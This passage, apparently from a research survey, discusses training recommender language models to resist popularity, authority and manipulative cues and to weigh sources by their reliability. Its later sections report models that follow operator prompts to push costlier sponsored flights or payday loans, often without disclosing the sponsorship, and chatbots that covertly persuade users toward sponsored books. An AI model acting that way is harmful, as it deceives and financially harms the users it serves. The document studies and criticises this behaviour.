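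The developers also compared EIT with two general methods for stopping a model from relying on patterns that may not hold elsewhere. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for patterns that predict the answer equally well in every group. On popularity claims, EIT had the highest robustness rate, at 80.0%, compared with 76.2% for IRM and 74.0% for GroupDRO. On misleading authority cues, EIT had the lowest accuracy, at 75.6%, compared with 78.3% for IRM and 75.9% for GroupDRO. EIT's robustness rate on those cues varied by about three points between training runs, so the differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

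GroupDRO and IRM were probably at a disadvantage because the questions were grouped only by whether they contained a cue. Separating misleading cues from supportive ones would have given both methods direct evidence that the cue's relation to the answer changes.

### Which part of the training does the work

The balance matters because Qwen3-4B, when trained only on misleading cues, learned to move away from whatever was popular. Its robustness rate under misleading popularity claims rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, slightly more than with EIT. Under supportive claims, the rate fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, whereas EIT kept it at 89.7%. Averaged over both kinds of claim, the model was hardly more robust than before training.

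A second ablation offers less support for the principle behind EIT. With balanced cues and an accuracy reward, following the cue already earns nothing on average. Yet when the developers kept the balanced cues but removed the independence reward, robustness under misleading claims was only 65.8%. Rewarding accuracy alone left the model indistinguishable from the untrained one.

The likely reason is that a useless habit can persist if it doesn't reduce the reward. On a question the model cannot answer, following the cue is right as often as it is wrong, so an accuracy reward neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. Following the cue reduces the reward only on questions the model would otherwise get right. The independence reward further discourages the habit whenever a misleading cue succeeds, and it is also why the overall reward favors distrust.

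That tilt did little visible harm in the experiments, since supportive popularity claims still helped the model. But it isn't clear whether EIT needs the tilt or just a larger difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Raising $\gamma_2$ to 1.0 would remove the tilt while keeping a strong penalty for following misleading cues.

### Talk of independence without the reasoning

The developers also fine-tuned models to imitate written examples of independent reasoning. One test question asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors and offered 900 and 100 as answers, with a note that 61 people favoured 900. The fine-tuned model wrote that it should not let popular opinion influence its judgement, then answered 100 without factoring either number. The model trained with EIT worked out that 900 is $2^2\times3^2\times5^2$ and that 100 has only two prime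 factors.

In 50 sampled responses per method, the developers looked for phrases about thinking independently and for actual checks, such as a calculation or derivation.

| Training | Phrases about independence | Actual checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45% |
| Imitation | 89% | 12% |
| EIT | 72% | 91% |

Stock phrases about independence are easy to imitate, but apart from the small structure reward, EIT gives no reward for them unless the answer is right. The developers caution that the two methods differ in other ways, so this explanation is only suggestive.

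Imitation training cut Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy without a cue from 84.3% to 52.1%, close to chance. But the imitation-trained Qwen3-4B scored 82.0% without a cue and 80.5% under misleading popularity claims, only two or three points behind EIT. A model that gets four out of five hard questions right is doing more than reciting phrases, even if its written answers rarely show how it chose. Its choices were less stable than EIT's, though, with a robustness rate of 68.8% under misleading claims, compared with 80.0%.

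### Does the trained model still accept a correct endorsement?

The developers also tested whether EIT makes a model too sceptical, using expert endorsements that always supported the correct answer. Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy with these endorsements from 84.67% to 89.33%, while its accuracy without them barely changed (77.33% to 76.67%). The benefit from a correct endorsement therefore grew from 7.3 to 12.7 percentage points. The developers take this as evidence that EIT teaches verification.

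The test rules out blanket rejection of experts, but it can't show that the model verifies what they say, because a model that believed every expert would get a perfect score. The misleading endorsements in the main experiment lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy more after training than before. Together, the two results could just mean that the model had become more responsive to experts, right or wrong. To show verification, a model would have to follow the correct endorsements more often and the misleading ones less often on the same set of questions.

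EIT also gave the model no reason to learn which experts to believe, because no source in its training data was more reliable than another. A recommender trained this way on laboratory reports that were right only half the time would learn that laboratory reports are worthless, so informative cues need different training.

### What a recommender would need

EIT's developers did not test it on recommendation tasks. To use it for recommending products, papers or job candidates, a developer would need training examples with a known correct pick, cues that favor correct and incorrect options equally often, and options that are close in quality.

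Correct picks are the hardest to obtain at scale. Tang and colleagues constructed theirs by controlling how many criteria each option meets. Shops can get them more easily from their sales records. In *RecoAtlas*, Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) turned Amazon ratings and H&M purchases into training data for recommenders. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to search a catalogue and assemble sets of three to seven products. For musical instruments, the share of a held-out shopper's actual choices that the model recovered rose from 6.07% to 10.40%.

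Such records could undo EIT's effect, however. Aouali and colleagues warn that products bought together may reflect exposure and popularity, and that a purchase does not prove an item was the only suitable one. If shoppers bought coat B because a mountaineer praised it, a reward based on purchases also rewards the recommender for following the praise. With EIT's coefficients and two coats, a recommender choosing blindly does better by following the praise if shoppers bought the praised coat in more than 61% of cases.

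Balancing the cues takes more care when there are more than two options. BiasRecBench attaches its cues only to worse options, so training on it unchanged would resemble the ablation with misleading cues only. Putting the cue on the best option half the time would overcorrect. In a pool of five coats, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so a recommender could beat guessing by following praise that falls on the best coat 50% of the time. For the praise to be useless, it must fall on each coat equally often, which means on the best coat in one request out of five. The reward must also cover a case that cannot arise with two options, in which the recommender rejects the misleading praise but picks another wrong coat.

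Developers have to balance each feature separately. EIT's guarantee covers only the cue that the developer adds, and a recommender could still exploit another pattern, such as longer descriptions for the best options. Brand names and list positions would need the same treatment as praise, with each name and each position belonging to the best option equally often.

Narrow quality gaps matter because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. If each of eight answers is right with probability $p$, the chance that they all earn the same accuracy reward is

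$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

In recruitment, GPT-4o's accuracy under an authority cue was 99.0% with a two-criterion lead and 73.5% with a one-criterion lead. At these accuracies, about 92% of groups would provide no training signal with the two-criterion lead, compared with about 9% with the one-criterion lead. The real shares would be higher because some requests are easier than others.

A developer can estimate a suitable rating gap between two products from how strongly a cue sways the model. In Chu and Hou's experiments, an authority claim had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars, so a model choosing between products whose ratings differ by roughly that much should sometimes pick the better one and sometimes follow the cue. The right gap will shrink during training, because a model that learns to resist the cue starts to answer prompts with larger gaps correctly every time.

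The opposite problem arises when a cue is so strong that it misleads the model in all eight answers. *DAPO* (2025) describes a large-scale training system that discards uninformative groups and draws other prompts, which here would remove the requests on which the bias is worst. Those requests would stay in training if the developer started with weaker praise or a wider gap between the coats, until the model sometimes picked the right one. Narrow gaps produce many close comparisons, where EIT's coefficients can reward the worse pick, so a developer who presents the coats in pairs should set $\gamma_2$ to twice $\gamma_1$.

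## Training trust in proportion to reliability

A recommender can learn which endorsements to trust only if some sources in its training data are right more often than others. Yang and Yeung divide selectivity into three requirements for the same model. Suppose a recommender has picked coat A and then receives an objection.

| Demand | What the recommender reads | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | The shopper insists on B without giving a reason | Keep A |
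| Update | A source that is right 95% of the time favours B | Switch to B |
| Reject | A source that is right 50% of the time favours B | Keep A |

A model that never changes its pick resists bias and rejects unreliable advice, but it cannot update on reliable advice. If a model instead follows anyone who states an accuracy figure, it may resist bias and update on reliable advice, but it fails to reject unreliable advice.

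### A reward that ignores reliability

Much of the training against sycophancy rewards a model only for keeping its answer against bare disagreement and for changing it when a source gives testimony. The labels don't depend on how often the source is right, so a model that accepts all testimony gets as much reward as one that accepts testimony only from reliable sources.

Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on such data using preference optimisation and varied the weight on the updating examples. The worthless source in their test answers two-choice questions correctly half the time.

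| Weight on updating | Updates on a reliable source | Rejects a worthless source | Sum of the two | Resists bare pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Untrained | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| Untrained, told the rule | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 0.23 |

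As the rate of updating on the reliable source rises from 0.00 to 0.97, the rate of rejecting the worthless one falls from 0.85 to 0.00. The two rates would add up to 1 for a model that followed both sources equally often. They add up to between 0.84 and 1.08 for the trained versions, compared with 1.19 for the untrained model and 1.32 for the untrained model with the rule in its prompt. The training therefore removed most of the model's ability to tell the two sources apart.

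A more elaborate reward can have the same gap. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built a five-part reward that includes terms for staying close to the answer the model gives without pressure and for following the supplied documents. Training with it reduced some kinds of sycophancy by up to 17 points, even though those kinds were absent from training. The scheme treats a doctor's explanation of how a drug acts as evidence, but treats the bare statement "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. That is sensible when nobody can check the credentials, but it gives no weight to a real physician's unexplained opinion.

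### Resisting pressure at the expense of evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how training against pressure affects a model's use of evidence in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. A model first answered a question. If it was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, it received a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. The researchers used preference optimisation to train four small open models to keep right answers, to accept evidence, or to do both, and tested them on held-out questions from the same four datasets.

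The table shows the change in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets, with the note presented as a reference.

| Dataset and training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Fact-checking, accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Fact-checking, both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths, resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 |
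| Maths, accept evidence | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Maths, both | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, training against pressure reduced corrections by more percentage points than it increased the right answers kept. Corrections fell by 48.9 points when the note was presented as the user's own claim. Across all four models, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at accepting at least one form of the note. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more afterwards.

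Training on both kinds of example improved both resistance and updating in nine of the 16 combinations, so the conflict between them is common but avoidable in some cases. However, every note in these tests supported the right answer, so the experiment never required models to reject a bad source, and a model that believed every note would get a perfect score for updating.

Current large models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but its rate also rose less when the source was trustworthy, by six points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may simply hold its original answers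 more firmly, but that can't explain a second result, which compared each model with itself. Instructions against deferring to the user also made models follow trustworthy sources less often, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The drop in following users was closely correlated with the drop in following trustworthy sources (0.87).

Part of the reason may be that deferring to users and believing credible sources depend on some of the same weights in a model. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models to zero, choosing weights that supported deference to the user. The models then also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the experimenters instead selected 1,000 weights that supported belief in such sources, about a third were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection on new examples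 gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The shared weights make selective training harder but don't rule it out.

### Learning from both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on conversations in which changing the answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Two small models discussed trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically or to be receptive, and the conversation branched from each reply. The score of a reply $y$ is

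$$s(y)=\operatorname{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)}s(y')$$

where $\operatorname{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ contains the replies that directly follow it. A reply therefore earns credit for right answers later in the conversation as well as its own.

The experimenters used pairs of alternative replies with different answers and scores as training data for preference optimisation. Examples of resistance were more common, so they dropped some to balance the two kinds. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on held-out trivia questions.

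| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model trained only to resist almost stopped accepting corrections and got no better at keeping right answers. Its results varied widely between runs, probably because in some of them it learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training improved both skills. It also kept accuracy at about 73% when a user asked whether the model was sure, a question that cut the untrained model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%.

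This success depends on the model's own knowledge. In the 8B version, the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the proposed one were enough to predict 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. The model switched when the other answer seemed more plausible, whoever proposed it. A recommender could use this skill when a reviewer points out that coat B's listing says "water-resistant", since it can reread the listing. But if a laboratory reports that B's seams last five years, the recommender can't judge the report from the listing and has to rely on the laboratory's record.

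### Putting the source's reliability in the prompt

As a remedy, Yang and Yeung state the source's reliability and make the right response depend on it. In their benchmark, a set of clues makes one of two answers about 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% likely. A source then asserts the other answer and says how often the source is right. The model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's own confidence.

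| Training on Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| None, with the rule in the prompt | 0.72 |
| Imitation of the right responses | 0.50 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.84 |
| Same, with switch and keep examples on different questions | 0.80 |
| A different preference-optimisation loss | 0.86 |

The gain seems to require a contrast between right and wrong responses, because training the model to imitate the same right responses failed. It does not depend on a particular loss, or on showing the model a reliable and an unreliable source on the same question. Preference optimisation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.87. The trained Qwen model also met the three demands much better than any version trained without reliability labels. It resisted bare pressure 74% of the time, always updated on the reliable source, and always rejected the worthless one.

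However, an accuracy of 0.84 does not by itself show that the model learned the rule. Training used six reliability values from 50% to 95%. If the test covered each combination of these values and the four confidence levels equally often, a model that followed every source with reliability above 75% and ignored its own confidence would be right in 20 of 24 combinations, or 83%.

The point at which the model switches is better evidence. On questions where its confidence should be about 60%, the trained model needed a source to be about 75% reliable before it usually switched, on average across three training runs. At 90% confidence, it needed about 89%. Under the rule, the switching point would rise by 30 percentage points between these two levels of confidence. It rose by 14, so the model's confidence affected the switching point about half as much as it should.

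The model generalized to new figures only to a limited extent. Its accuracy was 0.66 on four held-out reliability values (55%, 65%, 75% and 85%). Never switching would score 0.63 if those values also appeared equally often at each confidence level. The model did well when the prompt gave percentages instead of the decimals used in training (0.81), but not when it gave frequencies such as 3 of 4 comparable cases (0.43). The failure on frequencies matters for shops, where a record is often a count, such as 19 satisfied buyers out of 20.

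To separate track record from prestige, Yang and Yeung tested the models against the senior expert whose audited accuracy is only 50%. The trained model kept its answer against this expert 85% of the time, compared with 44% for the untrained model. But the trained model also kept its answer too often when an anonymous commenter with 90% audited accuracy disagreed, so part of the improvement against the expert may come from a general reluctance to switch.

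### A seller can state any figure

In the prestige test, the source's own testimony included its audited accuracy. Yang and Yeung also tested a case where an independent audit gave one figure and the source then claimed another. The trained model made the choice supported by the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. Moving the audit closer to the decision raised the trained model's rate to 56%, but its choices then hardly varied with reliability. Although training had improved the model's use of stated figures, it had made the model worse at detecting false ones.

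For a recommender this is a serious weakness. Suppose it is 70% sure that coat A is better, and the seller of coat B says that B was preferred by an expert panel that is "right 95% of the time". If the recommender takes this claim at face value, its probability that A is better falls to 11%. But any seller can make the same claim about any coat, so a model trained this way on ordinary listings would favor the seller who invents the highest number.

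In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that models could detect fabricated statistics when they examined them in isolation. But when the same models combined several sources, they gave fabricated statistics about as much weight as valid ones as long as the text sounded methodical, even when the confidence intervals were statistically impossible.

A shop could put each source's record in a separate field that sellers cannot edit. The training data would then need cases where that field contradicts the seller's text and the right choice follows the field. Yang and Yeung say their method would need such cases, but they did not train on any.

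### Learning from a source's past answers

The closest tested remedy shows the model its advisers' past answers instead of a stated reliability figure. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model other models' earlier answers along with their answers to the current question. Their first experiments used two of these advisers, one always right and one always wrong.

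A reward for correct final answers barely taught the model to use this record, and it mostly judged the current answers instead. The experimenters tested this by making the adviser with the good record wrong on the current question and the other adviser right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell only from 75.7% to 67.6% when it saw the advisers' answers, and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% when it also saw their reasoning.

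Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the record, describes each adviser and names the most reliable one. It then answers the current question using its own description and the advisers' answers. With answers alone, accuracy on the programming problems was 77.0% when only the final answer was rewarded, and 89.2% when naming the right adviser earned a separate reward. Adding that reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy to 55.4%, because the model learned to guess the reliable adviser from the current answers instead of the record.

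A recommender could similarly read a reviewer's past verdicts and how those coats turned out before seeing what the reviewer says about coat B. A seller's claim about its own accuracy could not influence that step. Real records would be much less clear than those used by Zhou and colleagues, who mostly used five past questions and ensured that one adviser was strong. If 1,000 reviewers each guessed which of two coats was better, about 31 of them would be right five times out of five, and a seller could quote one of them.

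A good record can also be exploited. With the two-step method, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40% when the adviser with the good record gave a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that a trusted source may later fail or come under someone else's control. For example, a reviewer could judge coats honestly for a year and then start accepting money for favourable reviews.

### Who could supply reliability labels?

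The strongest models may now be limited more by a lack of information about reliability than by their ability to use it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with unreliable partners. The prompt stated how the partners behaved and the costs of mistakes and checks. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and all six paid for checks that were not worth the cost. A real shop would first have to find out for itself how its sources behave.

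Models cannot yet fill this gap from memory. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) told 13 models, up to GPT-5, that a named news outlet had given a particular answer to a numerical question. The models changed their answers only slightly more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. The models' own ratings of the outlets agreed only moderately with outside ratings (a correlation of 0.41).

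Outside ratings are most developed for news. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that combines several sets of ratings, which broadly agree with one another. But each outlet gets a single score covering all subjects, and ratings by subject are not available at scale. Labels often come from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

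Reviewers, venues and certifiers would need different records:

- A shop could compare the coats a reviewer praised with the coats that buyers returned because they leaked. It has the data, but it also earns money from sales and sponsored listings, so an outside body would have to audit the labels.
- A conference could ask a second group of reviewers to grade a sample of its papers. That would measure agreement between reviewers, which is weaker than showing that the papers' results hold up.
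- A regulator could link safety certificates to later recalls and accidents. These are rare and come late, so a careless certifier might keep a clean record for years.

Shoppers' impressions of a reviewer would be a poor measure of the reviewer's reliability. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in experiments that people matched their reliance on an adviser to its reliability when they learned the right answers, but found no significant evidence that they did so otherwise. Someone who buys coat B on a reviewer's advice rarely finds out how coat A would have performed, so a "helpful" vote may be weak evidence that the advice was right.

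Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) propose a different rule for fact-checking in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, because reliability labels can be wrong or out of date. A label should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search for more evidence, but the verdict should depend only on what the evidence says. When they swapped high and low labels without changing the texts, small Qwen3 models changed 4% to 23% of their confident verdicts, mostly to or from "not enough information". Reinforcement learning for correct verdicts raised this rate from 10.5% to 15.0% in the 8B model, although the reward did not use the labels. Training on each claim with both the original and the swapped labels lowered the rate from 8.9% to 7.8% in the 4B model and had no detectable effect in the 8B model.

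This rule suits a recommender that can judge the evidence itself. If the label on a detailed rain test drops from high to low, looking for another test is better than immediately abandoning the coat. But if two laboratories report opposite results from equally careful tests and no third test is available, the recommender can only use the laboratories' records to choose between the coats.

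## Rewarding the user's interest and grounded reasons

A recommender that weighs its sources correctly still needs a reward that defines a good pick, and developers can define a good pick in several ways. Suppose the pool for the coat request also contains coat D, which is waterproof, is rated to −12 °C and costs 195 dollars.

| What the reward measures | Which pick earns it |
|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | A or D |
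| Choosing what reliable evidence supports | A, which is warmer and cheaper |
| Improving the shopper's actual outcome | D, if it is much lighter and the shopper will mostly carry the coat in a rucksack but didn't think to say so |

These definitions let a cue influence the recommendation in different ways. If the reward covers only the stated requirements, the model can choose D over A because of praise for D without losing any reward. A reward based on evidence prevents this, but it depends on what the shopper and the listings mention. The shopper's outcome matters most, but it is the hardest of the three to measure.

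### Meeting requirements: ChatGPT's shopping model

A deployed recommender illustrates the first definition. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 mini that the company trained for shopping with reinforcement learning. The model asks about budget and preferences, searches the web for a few minutes and writes a buyer's guide. OpenAI tested it on difficult requests with many constraints and measured "product accuracy", the percentage of products in each response that meet the user's requirements.

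Reports disagree on the share of products that met every requirement. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported 64% for the shopping model, 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 37% for ChatGPT Search. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Adds Shopping Research For Product Discovery* reported 52% for the shopping model and the same 37% for ChatGPT Search. Even at the higher figure, more than a third of the shopping model's products missed at least one requirement.

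Product accuracy is a weak measure of resistance to cues. It would fall if the mountaineer's praise put coat B in the guide, because B is not waterproof, but it would stay the same if the praise moved D ahead of A. The announcement describes no test of the same requests with and without praise. It is also unclear from the announcement whether product accuracy or something else was the reward in training.

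OpenAI says it trained the model to read "trusted sites" and cite reliable sources. This could help against fake review sites, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI decides which sites to trust. Even on a trusted site, the model could treat a seller's praise as reliable, because it reads retailers' product pages directly and those pages contain the sellers' own descriptions.

The product has changed since its launch. OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* on 13 February 2026 that it was removing GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT, but the entry doesn't mention the shopping model. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT was taking more of its product picks from "feed-integrated sources". Product feeds are files of product data that merchants supply. The accuracy figures from 2025 may therefore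 not describe the current service, which seems to rely more on information from sellers.

### Choosing what the evidence supports

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to act for a user when other parties have opposing interests. Part of the training teaches a model to keep the user's secrets in a negotiation, such as the most they would pay. The rest concerns manipulation and is close to product recommendation.

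Each of the 3,598 manipulation cases contains a user's requirements, three options and a shuffled list of evidence cards. Two to five cards are genuine and two to five are manipulative, but they aren't labelled as such. The cases cover financial products, shopping and similar consumer choices, and judgements about news, politics and health. They include 75 types of manipulation, such as invented expert endorsements, fake reviews, scarcity claims and sponsored rankings. The right answer is the option that the genuine cards support. Huang and colleagues kept a case only if two other models, which saw no manipulative cards, agreed on that answer.

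The model names an option and gives one to four reasons, each citing at least one card. It then earns

$$R=-1+(2-\eta)D+\eta F$$

where $D$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. $F$, which the paper calls faithfulness, is the average support for the reasons. A second language model scores each reason from 0 to 1 by how well the genuine cards it cites establish it. The weight $\eta$ is 0.5, so $R=-1+1.5D+0.5F$.

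| Decision | Reasons | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Fully supported | −1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Right | Unsupported | −1 + 1.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Wrong | Fully supported | −1 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Wrong | Unsupported | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 |

Any right decision earns at least one point more than any wrong one, so when the model's sampled answers include both, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one by having better citations. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only through $F$. Suppose four have $F=1$ and four have $F=0.8$. Their rewards are −0.5 and −0.6, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1. A group with four right and four wrong answers, all equally well supported, would get the same advantages. On questions the model always gets wrong, training therefore pushes it towards better-supported reasons for wrong answers.

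The model can also raise $F$ by giving fewer reasons. If three reasons have support of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, their average is 0.70. Leaving out the weakest raises the average to 0.95 and increases the reward by 0.125. The trained models gave about 2.3 to 2.9 reasons per answer, down from 3.4 to 3.7 before training. Even among correct decisions, $F$ rose from about 0.8 to between 0.94 and 0.99, and dropping weak reasons probably accounts for only part of that rise.

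### What the training improved

The table shows the share of correct decisions, followed by faithfulness, on held-out cases. The prompt instructs the model to consider the user's goals and which information someone may have supplied to influence the decision.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with the prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9%, 85.8% | 87.4%, 92.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1%, 87.4% | 82.6%, 90.4% | – |
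| Qwen3-4B | 53.7%, 62.0% | 73.2%, 68.6% | 65.7%, 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6%, 70.6% | 64.1%, 73.5% | 71.3%, 98.6% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6%, 46.3% | 54.4%, 48.9% | 80.5%, 95.4% |

Training improved both accuracy and faithfulness in all three small models, with faithfulness rising more. Qwen3-4B, however, made more right decisions with the prompt alone than after training. That may be because the main training runs used two secrecy cases for every manipulation case. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on manipulation cases alone, it made the right decision 86.0% of the time, with a faithfulness of 99.1%. This is about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on this test, though it comes from a single training run.

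These figures can't show how much of the gain comes from resisting manipulation, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure the models' accuracy on the genuine cards alone as a baseline. They acknowledge that a model may decide wrongly either because a manipulative card misled it or because it couldn't work out the answer from the genuine cards.

A sample of 100 answers from the trained Marin-8B suggests that the second problem now causes most of its errors. It made 22 wrong decisions, and in 19 of them its reasons were well supported. In one case, a user asked whether the evidence supported a claim that outsiders had influenced a policy decision. The model answered "Supported" and cited a genuine statement that the decision had used only authorised evidence, which is, if anything, evidence against the claim. The reason earned full marks for faithfulness because the scoring checks only whether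 the card contains what the model reports, not whether the reason justifies the decision.

Manipulation still worked occasionally. The same model recommended an investment because "only three" allocations remained that quarter, and cited nothing else.

### Persuasive cards that are always wrong

Huang and colleagues split the cases at random into training and test sets, so all 75 types of manipulation appear in training and none is new at test time. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the manipulative cards from prompts that specified the type of manipulation. The researchers warn that the trained models may have learned to recognise the style of those cards instead of judging the evidence.

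A model could also use an even simpler strategy of ruling out whatever the persuasive cards support, because every manipulative card supports a wrong option. That leaves at most two of the three options, so even a random guess is right at least half the time. Training Qwen3-4B on misleading popularity claims alone taught it to move away from popular answers, and training on these cards could similarly teach a model to move away from options with persuasive support. A test in which some persuasive cards support the right option would show whether the model had learned to do this.

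The manipulative cards are also designed to carry no valid information. The model needs some judgement to separate them from the genuine cards, but it never sees an endorsement, a cashback offer or a popularity claim that should change its decision. Ignoring all of these is always right in training, so the reward can't train the model to recognise when one of them matters. A shopping recommender trained this way might disregard a real discount that brings a coat within the shopper's budget.

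### When someone else pays for the pick

So far, the developer has wanted the best pick for the user. A developer who earns a commission may reward something else. Suppose the reward is 1 for picking the better of two coats, plus a bonus $w$ for picking the sponsored one. If the recommender believes with probability $p$ that the unsponsored coat is better, its expected rewards are

$$\text{unsponsored: } p\qquad\qquad\text{sponsored: } (1-p)+w$$

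so it does better by picking the sponsored coat whenever $p<(1+w)/2$. With a bonus of 0.2, it should pick the sponsored coat unless it is more than 60% sure that the other one is better. A small commission would therefore change only close decisions, and a test with a large quality gap could miss it completely.

No one has published an experiment of this kind on a commercial recommender, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond when the operator asks for favouritism in the prompt. They identified seven kinds of conflict between user and advertiser, such as hiding a sponsored product's flaw or recommending a paid service for a task the model could do itself. In the main experiment, a model booking flights could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The operator suggested in the prompt that the model prioritise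 the sponsoring airlines but did not require it.

Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models recommended this flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%).

When users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, the models often suggested a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, but on average the models did not mention the sponsorship in 65% of these suggestions. In another test, the prompt told models to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the loans to a user in financial trouble, while the other nine models recommended them at least 60%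 of the time.

Instructions to put the customer first helped with many models, but two, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time. A request from the user may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that asking for a table, in about thirty tokens, removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A table probably helps because it puts the two prices side by side.

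Wu and colleagues created the incentive only through prompts, but they note that a developer could build it into a training reward. The resulting bias would be harder to spot than one created by a prompt, and possibly stronger. The models in the experiment responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to the user's finances, but a reward that included the commission would train them to respond to it directly.

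### Users may not notice or object

Rewarding outcomes, such as whether customers keep what they choose, may not avoid these problems. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) show one difficulty in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to receive. A random fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so without outside influence, readers would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

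The detection score in the table is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
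| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had little effect, while persuasion nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search engine. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. In ACES, by contrast, a "Sponsored" tag made AI shoppers less likely to buy a product.

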